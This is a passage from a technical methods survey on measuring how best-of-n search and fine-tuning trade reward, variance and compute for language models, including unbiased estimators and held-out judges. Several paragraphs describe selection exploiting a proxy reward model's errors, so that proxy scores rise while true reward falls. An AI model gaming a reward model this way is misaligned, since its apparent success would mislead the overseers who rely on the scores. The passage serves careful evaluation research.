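Above the break-even number of prompts, search uses more compute. If scoring an answer takes half as much compute as generating it, best-of-16 uses 24 units per prompt and the break-even point falls to about 43,000 prompts. The compute used to build the reward model doesn't affect the comparison because both methods use that model.

Ignoring the compute needed for scoring, search over Q prompts uses as much compute as fine-tuning when it generates 1 + 1,000,000/Q candidates per prompt. That is 16 candidates for 67,000 prompts and 4 for 333,000. Based on the table, search would be both better and more consistent for a service with 67,000 prompts. For one with 333,000, the two methods would be equally good on average, but the fine-tuned model would be more consistent.

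The break-even point also depends on the baseline. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) reports that fitting a controller to set the amount of search used about 30 million tokens. The controller had saved that many tokens after about 14,000 queries compared with the best fixed search width, but after only 7,000 compared with always searching at the maximum width.

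### What to record

True reward should come from judges that played no part in the selection. In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI researchers selected answers with one reward model and scored them with another, trained on a separate part of the data. The second model's scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but the researchers expected them to become too high at large n, because selection would eventually exploit that model's errors too. Wahi adds that new prompts can reveal memorised cases, but a biased judge will repeat its bias on them. The experiment therefore needs new prompts, new judges, and human ratings for at least a sample of the selected answers.

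Reporting the same scores that were used to select the winner overstates reward, even if the judge has no consistent bias. Many judges are language models that can score the same candidate differently each time, and selection favours candidates that got lucky scores. In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) propose a remedy that needs several scores per candidate. With three scores, the evaluator picks a winner using two and records the winner's third score, then repeats this with each score held out in turn and averages the results. This gives an unbiased estimate for a system that selects using two scores. They prove that the same three scores cannot give an unbiased estimate for a system that selects using all three. That would need a fresh score for the winner. These methods remove the effect of lucky scores but not any consistent bias in the judge.

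Serious failures may not show up in the average and variance of true reward. Suppose one system's answers earn 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, while another's earn 0.6 or 1.2 with equal probability. Both systems have an average of 0.9 and a variance of 0.09, but the worst tenth of answers average 0 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Experimenters should therefore also report the average of the worst tenth of answers to each prompt, or another measure of the lower tail.

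Measuring output diversity requires repeated answers to the same prompt, and Kirk and colleagues gave no figures of this kind for best-of-n. For open-ended questions, Hägele and colleagues converted each final answer, excluding the reasoning before it, into an embedding vector and calculated the variance of the vectors. A measure of word overlap would add information about phrasing.

The gap between proxy and true reward is meaningful only if both are on the same scale. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference model averaged zero, set the variance of the gold scores to one, and rescaled the proxy to match the gold model's preferences. Wahi recommends also reporting how much the gap has changed from the reference model's, to separate the error that optimisation adds from the error already there.

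*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) avoids the problem of units by replacing each reward with its rank among stored answers to the same prompt. But if a fine-tuned model's answers all score higher than the stored ones, they all receive the top rank and their variance appears to be zero.

### Repeated runs on each prompt

The most direct way to estimate within-prompt variance is to run every arm R times on each prompt, with n new candidates for each run. The experimenter calculates the variance of the R rewards for each prompt, dividing by R − 1, and then averages these variances over prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the law of total variance to separate within-prompt variance from the variance between questions.

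The variance of the prompt averages slightly overstates the differences between prompts, because each average contains sampling noise. Subtracting the within-prompt variance divided by R, the number of runs per prompt, corrects this. If the within-prompt variance is 0.29 and the true between-prompt variance is 1, five runs per prompt would give an apparent between-prompt variance of about 1.06.

Hägele and colleagues found that 30 samples per question gave stable estimates. If rewards are normally distributed, 30 runs estimate the variance on one prompt with a standard error of about 26%, and averaging over 200 similar prompts reduces this to about 2%. With 30 runs on each of 200 prompts, a best-of-16 arm needs 96,000 generations, but only the 6,000 selected answers need judging. Estimates of the lower tail will be noisier, because the worst tenth of 30 answers is only three answers.

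Every arm answers the same prompts, so experimenters can compare the arms prompt by prompt and detect much smaller differences. Wang calculates that on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, an unpaired test with one answer per problem can distinguish two models with accuracy near 50% only if they differ by about 11 percentage points. Pairing the results and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

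### Reusing a pool of answers

Running a separate search for every n would waste most of the generated answers. *WebGPT* describes a cheaper estimator of average true reward. The program stores m answers to a prompt, sorts them by proxy score and averages the true reward of the winner over every possible subset of n answers. It does not need to list the subsets, because the i-th lowest answer has the weight

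C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, explain the weight by counting: the i-th answer wins a subset exactly when the other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 answers below it. The estimate is unbiased if the pool contains at least n independent answers. They also show that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists with fewer than k samples.

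With m = 4 and n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The lowest answer never wins, and the others win one, two and three pairs.

| Rank by proxy score | True reward | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.4 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
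| Estimated true reward | | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

The same four answers are enough to compute the whole curve, which here rises and then falls because the reward model scores its top-ranked answer too highly. If two answers have the same proxy score, Shah and Li average their weights so that the order in which the program stored them doesn't affect the result.

The saving is in generating answers, because judges may still have to label the whole pool. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) counts one label for every stored answer. Testing another reward model on the same pool then requires no new labels. Schweisthal and colleagues used 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or about 675,000 in all. Labelling that many is practical only when a program can check the answers. Their doubly robust method is an alternative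 when labels are expensive. For a single large n, judges can also concentrate on the highest-scoring answers. With m = 64 and n = 16, the top twelve carry 98% of the weight.

Subsets of one pool share answers, so they are not independent runs. With m = 64 and n = 16, the top answer wins a quarter of all subsets, and two random subsets have the same winner about 15% of the time, whereas independent searches would almost never return the same long text twice. Treating the subsets as separate runs would understate diversity, and usually variance too. When n = m, there is only one subset, so the apparent variance is zero whatever the true value. Dividing the 64 answers into four non-overlapping groups of sixteen gives four independent runs.

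Shah and Li treat each prompt, with its entire pool of candidates, as one observation when calculating confidence intervals. To compare two arms, they calculate one difference per prompt and base the interval on the spread of those differences. Counting every candidate or subset as an observation would make the interval much too narrow.

### Results that would support each claim

To show that search reduces variance, experimenters would have to find lower within-prompt variance of true reward for search than for plain sampling, with a confidence interval for the average per-prompt difference that excludes zero. Lower variance in the proxy's reward quantiles would not be evidence of this, because best-of-n guarantees it for continuous rewards. Experimenters should also check the average and lower tail of true reward, since consistently bad answers have low variance too. To claim that search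 makes the texts more alike, they would need the diversity measurements.

To show that fine-tuning reduces variance more than search does, a study would need to find lower variance in the fine-tuned model at equal true reward, across several independent training runs. An interval calculated over prompts for a single trained model does not capture variation between runs. If the imitation model also varied less than the search it was trained to match, training itself would be reducing variance. If it varied as much as the search and only the ordinary fine-tuned model varied less, the likelier cause would be that model's different training target.

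A method exploits the reward model more if its true reward is lower at the same proxy gain. The clearest case is when true reward falls while the proxy rises. A fair comparison would need to repeat the experiment with several reward models, because the ranking of methods can depend on which answers the reward model scores wrongly. In Wahi's five-answer example, one method can shift probability only along a fixed direction and by a limited amount. With the reward model that overrates rare answers, this restricted method ends with a true reward of 0.60, while heavy best-of-n search falls to 0.10. With the reward model that overrates a common, worthless answer, the restricted method falls to 0.04, almost as low as heavy search.
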